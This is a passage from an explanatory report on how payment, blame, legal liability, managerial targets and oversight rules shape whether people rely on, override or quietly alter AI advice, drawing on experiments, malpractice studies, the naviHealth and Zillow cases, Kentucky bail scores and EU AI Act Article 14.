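Haduong and Smith expected a financial penalty to improve how people used AI advice on hotel reviews. In their payment condition, participants gained 50 cents for each right answer and lost 80 cents for each wrong one. Being right was worth $1.30 more than being wrong, compared with 50 cents more in the ordinary condition.

People took more care, spending 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Among people who read explanations written by ChatGPT, RAIR fell by about 5% and RSR by about 8%, so they made worse use of both right and wrong advice. Among people who got no explanation, RSR fell by about 6%. The penalty helped only people who saw highlighted words, whose RAIR rose while their RSR stayed the same.

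The most likely reason is that trying harder doesn't help much on this task. People judge these reviews little better than chance, and reading one for longer may not reveal who wrote it. Haduong and Smith also guaranteed participants $20 an hour, which protected the worst performers from some of their losses.

A bonus had a similarly weak effect in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Without AI, raters were 67.3% accurate with no bonus and 68.9% accurate with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among raters with AI assistance, the bonus neither significantly raised accuracy nor reduced over-reliance. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, careful thought can reveal that the tempting answer is wrong.

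Bonuses can also reduce reliance too much. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that average reliance on AI fell from 0.505 without a bonus to 0.130 under one bonus scheme and 0.199 under another. The second scheme offered bonuses on only some cases, and reliance was 0.101 on those and 0.452 on the rest. Both schemes reduced reliance even on cases where the AI was better than people, but encouraging people to think for themselves helps only when they can do better than the advice they reject.

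### Answering for a decision

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone else, can affect behaviour even when no money is involved. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Having to answer for other goals, such as responding quickly, did not have the same effect. A manager who holds staff accountable for clearing a queue therefore shouldn't expect them to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

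*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 52 students performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. The experiment may have had little effect because pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. It is also possible that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible, in which case telling other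 pilots that they are accountable would achieve little.

Accountability can weaken some cognitive biases and strengthen others, according to a research review by Hall (2015). This may be partly because people who expect to defend a decision can look for either the right answer or the one that is easiest to defend.

### Using the adviser as cover

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested whether managers would keep a bad forecast to avoid explaining themselves. They asked 143 experienced managers to decide how many walking aids a company should produce. Each manager received a sales forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI. The forecasts were identical and deliberately poor, made with a method that lagged behind a rising trend.

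A manager whose final forecast missed actual sales by more than 10% had to write an explanation of at least 200 characters. Some managers were exempt if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it was.

| Average change to the forecast | Explanation always required after a large miss | No explanation if forecast left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

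The exception made managers stay closer to the human expert's bad forecast. Their average forecast error was also higher (18.40% versus 16.98%), though this difference could be due to chance. Managers showed no sign of using the AI as cover in the same way. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubt their superiors would accept an AI as the one to blame.

The difference between the human and the AI is uncertain (p = 0.059), and the exception applied to only 23 managers with a human expert and 33 with an AI. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI changed its protected forecasts by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% for the others. If that result holds, a conversational assistant might give people more protection from blame than ordinary forecasting software.

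People also seem to consider responsibility when choosing an adviser. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (Gazit, Arazy and Hertz, 2023), an experiment with 806 participants, found that people saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithms, and that this affected their preference for a human. Haduong and Smith describe this research as a survey of managers in which responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI, but the abstract describes an experiment in which people chose between advisers on medical and financial decisions. The experiment helps explain why people might avoid a good algorithm. It doesn't show whether managers who bear responsibility accept more of an AI's errors.

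### How mock jurors judge disagreement with an AI

AI may affect who gets blamed in court even if people can't easily shift blame to it at work. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists who were sued after missing an abnormality, which in one case was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

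| What jurors read about the brain scan | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein suggests that jurors tend to assume an AI is always right, so learning how often it makes errors gives them more sympathy for a radiologist who disagreed with it.

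In 2026, Bernstein's team reported a second experiment in which the AI flagged the bleed but the radiologist still missed it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, while 53% blamed one who had read it twice. A second reading takes time, so a hospital that rewards throughput discourages a practice that would reduce the blame its radiologists face. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice also reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

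When choosing a treatment, a doctor can depart from the AI's advice, from standard care or from both. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was.

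Grouping the American ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of agreeing with the AI from the effect of following standard care:

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among 248 German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, the AI's support raised the rating of a nonstandard dose from 5.31 to 6.07. The rating of the standard dose rose from 5.79 to 6.03, but that difference could be due to chance.

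The participants rated accepting and rejecting a nonstandard AI recommendation about equally. This suggests that malpractice law would not discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, although some legal scholars had feared it would. When the AI recommended standard care, participants clearly preferred doctors who accepted it.

All these participants read short written cases in which the patient had already come to harm. A real jury hears from opposing experts and discusses the case, and many mistakes never lead to a lawsuit. The experiments also didn't measure whether doctors change their decisions to avoid blame. But *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

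### When self-protection harms the patient

An invented example shows how blame could change a decision. A doctor must choose between two treatments, and an AI recommends one of them. The wrong treatment causes the patient 100 units of harm, whether or not the AI recommended it. The doctor's expected blame is 20 units for following the AI when it is wrong and 60 for overriding it when it is right.

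| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's loss if the doctor follows the AI | 0 | 100 |
| Patient's loss if the doctor overrides it | 100 | 0 |
| Doctor's loss from following the AI | 0 | 20 |
| Doctor's loss from overriding it | 60 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong, given everything the doctor knows about the case. Overriding is better for the patient when 100*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), so when *p* is above 50%. It is better for the doctor when 20*p* is greater than 60(1 − *p*), so when *p* is above 75%. In general:

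override when *p* > cost of overriding a right AI ÷ (cost of overriding a right AI + cost of following a wrong AI)

When the AI has a 50% to 75% chance of being wrong, a doctor who cares only about blame follows it even though it is probably wrong. At 60%, for example, the average harm to the patient is 60 if the doctor follows the AI and 40 if the doctor overrides it, but the average blame on the doctor is 12 for following it and 24 for overriding it.

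Most doctors also care about their patients. A doctor who gives the patient's losses the same weight as their own loses 120 by following a wrong AI and 160 by overriding a right one. The threshold then falls to 57%, which is much closer to the patient's but still too high.

Doubling the damages for every mistake would leave the threshold at 75%, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the two costs. Higher damages might still give the doctor a reason to investigate further before deciding. To change the threshold, a hospital or court has to change how blame for following the AI compares with blame for overriding it. If a documented second reading reduced blame for overriding a correct AI by the same proportion as in Bernstein's experiment, where it fell from 75 to 53, the doctor's cost for that error would fall from 60 to about 42 and the threshold to about 68%.

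Telling jurors about the AI's error rates could raise or lower the threshold, because it protects both doctors who override the AI and doctors who follow it when it is wrong. If it reduced the cost of following a wrong AI by a third and changed nothing else, the threshold would rise to 82%.

Blame can also cause under-reliance. If the doctor's penalty were 60 for following a wrong AI and 20 for overriding a right one, the threshold for overriding would be a 25% chance that the AI was wrong, so the doctor would reject advice that was up to 75% likely to be right. Doctors might face similar penalties if courts punished them for following unusual recommendations, as the legal scholars feared.

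Bernstein's percentages can't go straight into the table, because the radiologist missed a bleed in every version. A radiologist who follows a false alarm usually orders an unnecessary test, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose missing a bleed does the patient 100 units of harm and an unnecessary test does 5. Dismissing the AI's alert is then best for the patient only if the alert is more than 95% likely to be false. If dismissing a true alert does the radiologist 75 units of harm and ordering an unnecessary test does 1, the radiologist's threshold is almost 99%.

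The self-protecting radiologist would therefore order some tests that are not worthwhile for the patient. The extra blame for contradicting the AI explains little of this. If we replaced the 75% with the 56% from the version without AI, the threshold would still be about 98%, mainly because an unnecessary test has so little downside for the radiologist.

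## How authority affects whether people depart from the AI

Authority makes it harder or easier to disagree with the AI when a decision is due, whereas blame comes only after a mistake, if at all. A superior may want operators to follow the AI's output or to reach a certain answer. A rule may require anyone who departs from the output to give a reason or a signature. The AI may also have authority of its own if operators believe it knows better than they do.

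An employer whose staff never override an AI needs to know which of these is the cause. Teaching people that the AI makes mistakes won't help if they already know that and are afraid of their manager.

### A target for matching the prediction

The most detailed reporting on pressure from superiors concerns naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. naviHealth manages rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public insurance for older Americans. Its program nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient with a database of six million earlier patients. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees.

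In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay just under 101 days in total.

That leaves very little room. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and the target would allow fewer than five extra days, which a single patient with pneumonia could use up.

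Even unbiased predictions wouldn't make the target easy to meet. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but the number of days patients need varies around them with a standard deviation of six days. A case manager who gave all 27 patients exactly the time they needed would still miss the 1% target about 44% of the time, and the 3% target about 33% of the time, by chance.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned attempts to extend a stay and suggested retraining for people who kept trying. The employees also said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. A training document included a suggested reply for when a nursing home thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave: "Why would this patient be any different?"

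Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. Lynch had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it is unclear whether naviHealth was punishing her for departing from the algorithm.

The company's physicians could still overrule staff who did speak up. In 2021 several staff complained that physicians had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against the staff's recommendations. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

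UnitedHealth denied that it used the tool, or encouraged employees to use it, to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees by it alone. In a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group stated that case managers can approve care but only physicians can deny it, and that physicians do so without relying on nH Predict.

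Both accounts could be largely true. The company says case managers use nH Predict to help set the date for reviewing a patient, and then either approve a longer stay or refer the case to a physician. A case manager with a target to meet might review earlier and refer more often. Denials could then rise even if no physician looked at the prediction. How much they rose would depend on how carefully the physicians examined each case.

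The records of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, are harder to reconcile with the company's account. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Ross and Herman report that a naviHealth physician cited the prediction in asserting that she no longer qualified for care. But her insurer wasn't UnitedHealth, which didn't buy naviHealth until 2020, so her case is weak evidence about later practice.

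Patients and their families sued in 2023, arguing that UnitedHealth had broken its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over performance, pay and discipline records for its case managers, which may show what happened to those who exceeded the predictions. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. The lawsuit was ongoing in late September 2026.

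Two widely repeated figures don't settle that question either. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the first, a 90% error rate for the algorithm, to the lawsuit's claim that about 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. But according to the same lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The second figure, which the court cites from a Senate investigation, is that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth in 2019. That rate covers requests for approval before care began, while the 1% target applied to stays already in progress.

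### Needing permission to disagree

A rule can discourage disagreement even if no manager is watching the numbers. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. Beebe received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, but hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol after such an alert unless a physician approved an override. Beebe told the Journal that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood. The alert proved to be false.

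Scientific American reports that a charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency-room nurse, to give a patient intravenous fluids because of an AI sepsis alert. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter, a sign that the patient's kidneys were failing and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

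The alert in Hart's case may well have been right, but the standard treatment that followed it was dangerous for this patient. A hospital that recorded only whether nurses accepted or rejected alerts would have no good way to classify what Hart did.

Both stories come from nurses who disagreed with an alert and had good reason to. Reporters are less likely to hear about a nurse who wrongly dismissed one, and preventing that is the purpose of an approval rule. The rule's cost is that the nurse has to find a doctor and make the case, and pays that price even when she is right. The threshold formula for blame can include it:

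override when *p* > (harm from overriding a right alert + cost of asking) ÷ (harm from overriding a right alert + harm from following a wrong one)

Suppose that missing sepsis does 100 units of harm and following the protocol unnecessarily does 10. If asking is no burden to the nurse, she should override the alert when it is more than 91% likely to be false. If asking takes 5 units of time and worry, and she weighs these the same as harm to the patient, the threshold rises to about 95%. If it takes 10, the threshold reaches 100%, and she gains nothing by asking even when she is certain the alert is false.

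A good second opinion can offset this. If the doctor approves every justified request and catches half of the mistaken ones, asking becomes less risky for the patient, and with a penalty of 5 the threshold falls back to about 92%. A hospital could therefore keep its approval rule and still make overrides easier by having a doctor available to answer quickly and not punishing nurses for asking.

Requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't always stop people from disagreeing with the AI. The hotline workers in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, even when they needed approval to do so.

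### Judges who returned to old habits

From 2011, Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail soon after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

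The judges' departures were not necessarily mistakes. The risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, but the default also includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crimes by released defendants increased somewhat after the law. A judge who thought that releasing more people did not justify this increase could reject the default while fully accepting the score.

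*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019) found that the Kentucky law, which left judges discretion, also widened racial differences in bail. This was partly because judges in counties with a larger share of white residents followed the new default more. Individual judges also overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores.

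Requiring judges to give a reason doesn't prevent them from using their discretion in racially patterned ways if a stock phrase is enough. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, discusses felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' use of discretion around a risk score also followed racial patterns. Virginia did not require judges to record their reasons for these choices, so the pattern emerged only when economists studied many cases together. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision come with a statement of what would have changed it. By that standard, "missed two court dates last year" is a better reason for demanding bail than "flight risk," because someone else can check it and see whether the judge treats other defendants the same way.

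Kentucky's default had the force of law, but its influence on judges faded. Former naviHealth employees said the company's target dominated their work, even though it was only company policy. A plausible explanation is that naviHealth measured each case manager against the target every month and could fire them, while Kentucky's judges faced no comparable check on how often they departed from the default. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two groups differ in many other ways, including judges' tradition of independence.

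### The machine's own standing

People may also defer to a machine without being ordered to. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot made an obvious navigation error on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, although participants could have left through the door they came in by. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make the navigation error.

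In a small follow-up, the robot directed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The experiment shows that one visible error may not be enough to make people abandon a machine in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about authority, because participants in the main test had no way to know that the exit the robot indicated was worse than the entrance, and they might reasonably have expected a guide robot to know the exits. No group received the same directions from a person or a plain sign, so the experiment cannot show whether the robot had any special influence.

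In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy whichever label it had. The AI label gave the advice no extra authority with these physicians, and the radiologists' lower opinion of it didn't protect them from the wrong advice.

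An AI can also have too little authority. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet dispatchers who received alerts identified no more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. They were free to ignore the alerts, and it seems they often did.

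No study has established why the dispatchers were reluctant to act on the alerts. Hildt suggests poor training, lack of trust, and alerts that came without an explanation. The software also produced a fairly high number of false alarms, and sending an ambulance to each one could have delayed help for other patients. Some of the dispatchers' caution may therefore have been sensible, but the alerts could save lives only if they changed dispatchers' decisions.

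Colleagues can also add to an AI's authority. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes research on a hospital's sepsis alert system, whose users couldn't see why it had flagged a patient. One doctor advised coworkers to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians. A nurse who hears this from a doctor may defer to the software, the doctor or both, and an observer who sees only the nurse's decision can't tell which.

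Few experiments randomly vary a superior's instruction to follow an AI. The forecasting study by Aschauer and colleagues comes close, but it varied when managers had to explain themselves, not what a superior had told them to do. Most of the evidence on superiors therefore comes from journalism and court documents, which can show that pressure existed but can't measure how many decisions it changed, as an experiment could.

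A useful experiment would separate endorsing the AI from instructing people to follow it. An operator who believes the endorsement "This system is very accurate" should rely on the system more. The instruction "Follow this system unless you can prove it wrong" makes disagreement riskier without giving any information about accuracy. Researchers could give participants the endorsement, the instruction, both or neither, and randomly vary whether the AI's advice is right. If the instruction alone lowered RSR, that would be direct evidence that a superior can cause over-reliance without changing anyone's opinion of the AI.

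### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
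- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other biometric features, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

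These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses whether people can override the AI more directly than what happens to them if they do. A case manager with a 1% target can, in practice, still override it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions performance targets, although a regulator could argue that someone who risks dismissal for disagreeing lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse when the advice was flawed.

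Ben Green (2022) makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes, which research suggests people can't do reliably. The policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

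Clinicians have raised similar concerns. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) draws on discussions with 121 doctors and nurses and 35 ethicists and software engineers. Hospitals expect clinicians to check algorithms they have neither the training nor the time to understand. Van Voorst warns that this gives a false sense of security and could shift responsibility from the people who design and buy the technology to those who use it.

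The case for oversight rules is that operators often have information the system lacks. Hart saw a catheter, and the Allegheny workers had the caller's account. Without the right to override, that information would have been useless. Removing the human reviewer would also leave a flawed algorithm in place and give people harmed by a decision one fewer person to appeal to.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. He doesn't propose removing people from these decisions. His claim that people are unreliable overseers is well supported, particularly where they have no independent evidence to check the output against. He also claims that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, which is plausible but harder to test because researchers would need to know which systems agencies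 would have rejected without such rules.

UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict shows how the argument might work in practice, though in a private company under different law. The company says that physicians make every denial. That is a good answer if the physicians examine each case independently, but not if they mostly approve what reaches them. A rule that only requires a physician's decision is satisfied in either case. Regulators could distinguish between the two under Article 14 by testing whether systems are "effectively" overseen, for example by requiring organisations to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch.

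## How operators soften, alter or ignore what the AI reports

An operator who openly rejects an AI's output may have to give a reason or find a supervisor. Operators under pressure can often avoid both by changing what the next reader sees or by giving a warning less attention than it deserves.

### Smoothing away a warning

Suppose an AI scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100 four times a day, and nurses must call a doctor when a score reaches 40. The day's scores are 10, 12, 45 and 14. A nurse who reads each score calls the doctor after the third, but a manager who reads only the daily average of about 20 sees no sign of a problem.

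With the other three scores at 10, 12 and 14, the remaining one would have to be 124 to raise the average to 40. The scale stops at 100, so no single score could trigger an alert. Averaging the scores before applying the threshold effectively disables warnings of brief danger.

Averaging is sometimes reasonable. If the patient's risk was steady all day and each score contained some random error, the average of four scores is about twice as precise as any one of them, and the 45 was mostly noise. But if the risk really did rise for an hour, the average is misleading. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which of these happened, so someone has to look at the patient while the score is high. If the summary gives the highest score beside the average, the reader can at least see that there was something to look into.

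Replacing a probability with words can hide it in the same way. For example, an assistant might estimate a 35% chance that a supplier will miss a delivery, and say the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. The operator has one line for this in a weekly summary and writes "moderate risk". If the company should order spare stock whenever the chance is above 30%, the reader can no longer tell that it should. The operator could reasonably use the same words if next week's estimate were 22%.

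In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

A vague phrase such as "moderate risk" also protects the person who writes it, because it is hard to prove wrong. This gives operators a motive to smooth AI output, but there is little direct evidence of how often they do. The study of hand-copied vital signs on surgical wards found evidence against smoothing.

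Even when operators pass on the exact figure, people may misread it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or communicating uncertainty. Most of the 53 reported benefits, but 22 found that the format mattered, because some formats added mental effort or led people to infer more certainty from the AI's output than was warranted.

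### Adjusting a forecast

Companies have changed computer forecasts by hand for decades, so the evidence on adjusting is much better. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software predicted the demand for each product, and planners then changed the predictions they disagreed with.

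An earlier version of the research, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports that the three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer, adjusted 8% for one group of products and 14% for another. It made over 26,000 forecasts each week, which left little time to adjust them.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. For example, the software might predict 600 units, the planner might raise this to 650, and the company might sell 580. If the planners had made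 only their downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because a large change takes courage when senior managers may notice if it goes wrong. If so, planners shouldn't necessarily make bigger changes. Some of the small changes looked like a "calling card", made to show that the planner was still doing the job. A consultant also told them that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts, then get tired and accept the rest.

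These results are good evidence that people often make forecasts worse, but weaker evidence that pressure is the reason. Fildes and Goodwin mainly blame optimism, which planners may catch from colleagues in sales and marketing. The planners said that they aimed for accuracy and that senior managers did not change their final figures. If a planner honestly overestimates how much a promotion will increase sales, the forecast is a mistake rather than a response to pressure.

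Other researchers have looked at pressure more directly, including Galbraith and Merrill (1996) in *The politics of forecasting: Managing the truth?* Fildes and colleagues (2006) cite a study of a multinational company where 92% of forecasters thought internal politics influenced their forecasts, though the study did not cover the direction of that influence. They also cite research on 13 large manufacturers, where many forecasters faced different consequences for forecasting too high than for forecasting too low, and produced biased forecasts as a result.

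Unequal penalties make a biased forecast the sensible one to give. A forecaster who wants to keep the expected penalty as low as possible should choose the figure *f* for which:

chance that sales fall below *f* = penalty for forecasting too low ÷ (penalty for forecasting too low + penalty for forecasting too high)

Suppose an AI predicts sales of 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 100, and the forecaster's manager complains three times as much about each unit of shortage as about each unit left over. The fraction is then 3 ÷ 4, and the forecaster should report about 1,067, which sales have a 75% chance of falling below. A colleague who takes 1,067 to be the most likely level of sales will plan for too many, even though the AI's forecast and the forecaster's arithmetic are both correct.

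Similarly, upward changes by the retailer's planners appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling this figure a forecast. They advise estimating the most likely demand first, and only then adjusting it for the costs of having too much or too little stock.

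### Zillow's offers

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, started a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes to renovate and resell. An algorithm and human pricing experts set the offers. In early 2021 Zillow Offers was behind its target for buying homes. A senior executive told colleagues, "This is code red," according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022).

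A 2024 court order, reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), summarises the investors' allegations that Zillow then launched Project Ketchup, a programme in which managers added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. Zillow's purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, and the company credited better pricing models and strong demand.

Zillow agrees that it made manual adjustments but gives a different reason. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company says that house prices were rising at an unprecedented rate and that it didn't want to offer sellers too little. Price growth then slowed in the summer of 2021, and the adjustments "began to overshoot the mark".

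In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business. The lead investor's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) puts the write-down on its homes at more than $568 million. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal. The company's lawyers denied securities fraud, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Later that month Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement still needs a court's approval, and the allegations have not gone to trial.

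Both explanations of the adjustments could be true, because managers had a good reason to raise offers as well as a target that rewarded them for doing so. The investors' own complaint contains evidence that the algorithm was pricing homes too low. In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow earned about 5.5% before interest on the homes it sold, although it aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. A former employee recalled that the company concluded it was underestimating how fast prices were rising.

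Operators can keep an adjustment after the evidence that justified it is out of date. If the algorithm values a house at $400,000, a 7% overlay raises Zillow's offer to $428,000. That is about right if the algorithm is missing a 7% rise in prices, but if prices stop rising and the house sells for $400,000, Zillow loses $28,000 before other costs.

The overlays also make it hard to tell how well the algorithm worked. Zillow's chief executive said the company had been unable to forecast prices accurately and that its pricing error had reached 7% in some cases. The investors point out that this is about the size of the largest overlays. Someone who has only the final offers can't tell how much of the error came from the algorithm and how much from the managers.

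### The cost of shading a probability

When an operator changes a probability, the loss is easy to calculate if the original was well calibrated. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and the operator reports *r*. The expected Brier score, the average squared distance between the report and the outcome, is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that nobody can remove, and the second is the error the operator adds. If an assistant correctly gives a 30% chance of failure and the operator writes 10% to avoid an argument, the expected score worsens by 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.25. Writing 50% would worsen it by the same amount. Writing 25% adds only 0.0025, because the added error is the square of the change.

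The effect of changing the AI's figure depends on what the reader does with it. Suppose a $20,000 repair would prevent a $100,000 failure, so the repair is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 20%. If the AI reports 30% and the operator passes on 22%, the report is less accurate, but the reader still orders the repair. If the operator passes on 10%, the reader skips it, and the company takes on an expected loss of $30,000 to save $20,000.

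If the assistant's 30% warnings come true only 10% of the time, an operator who changes the 30% to 10% makes the report better calibrated, whatever the motive. An operator who lowers every warning to please a manager will sometimes, by luck, improve the reports of an assistant that exaggerates.

### When alarms are usually false

Operators can also leave a warning unchanged but pay little attention to it. When earlier false alarms are the cause, psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. Whether ignoring an alarm is a mistake depends on how often the alarm is right and how much harm a missed emergency would do.

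Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished between acting when an alarm sounds, which he called compliance, and assuming that all is well when it doesn't, which he called reliance. The two deserve different amounts of trust. Making an alarm more sensitive produces more false alarms but fewer missed emergencies, so its alerts become less trustworthy and its silence becomes more so. An invented hospital with 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis, could set the same alarm in two ways:

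| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
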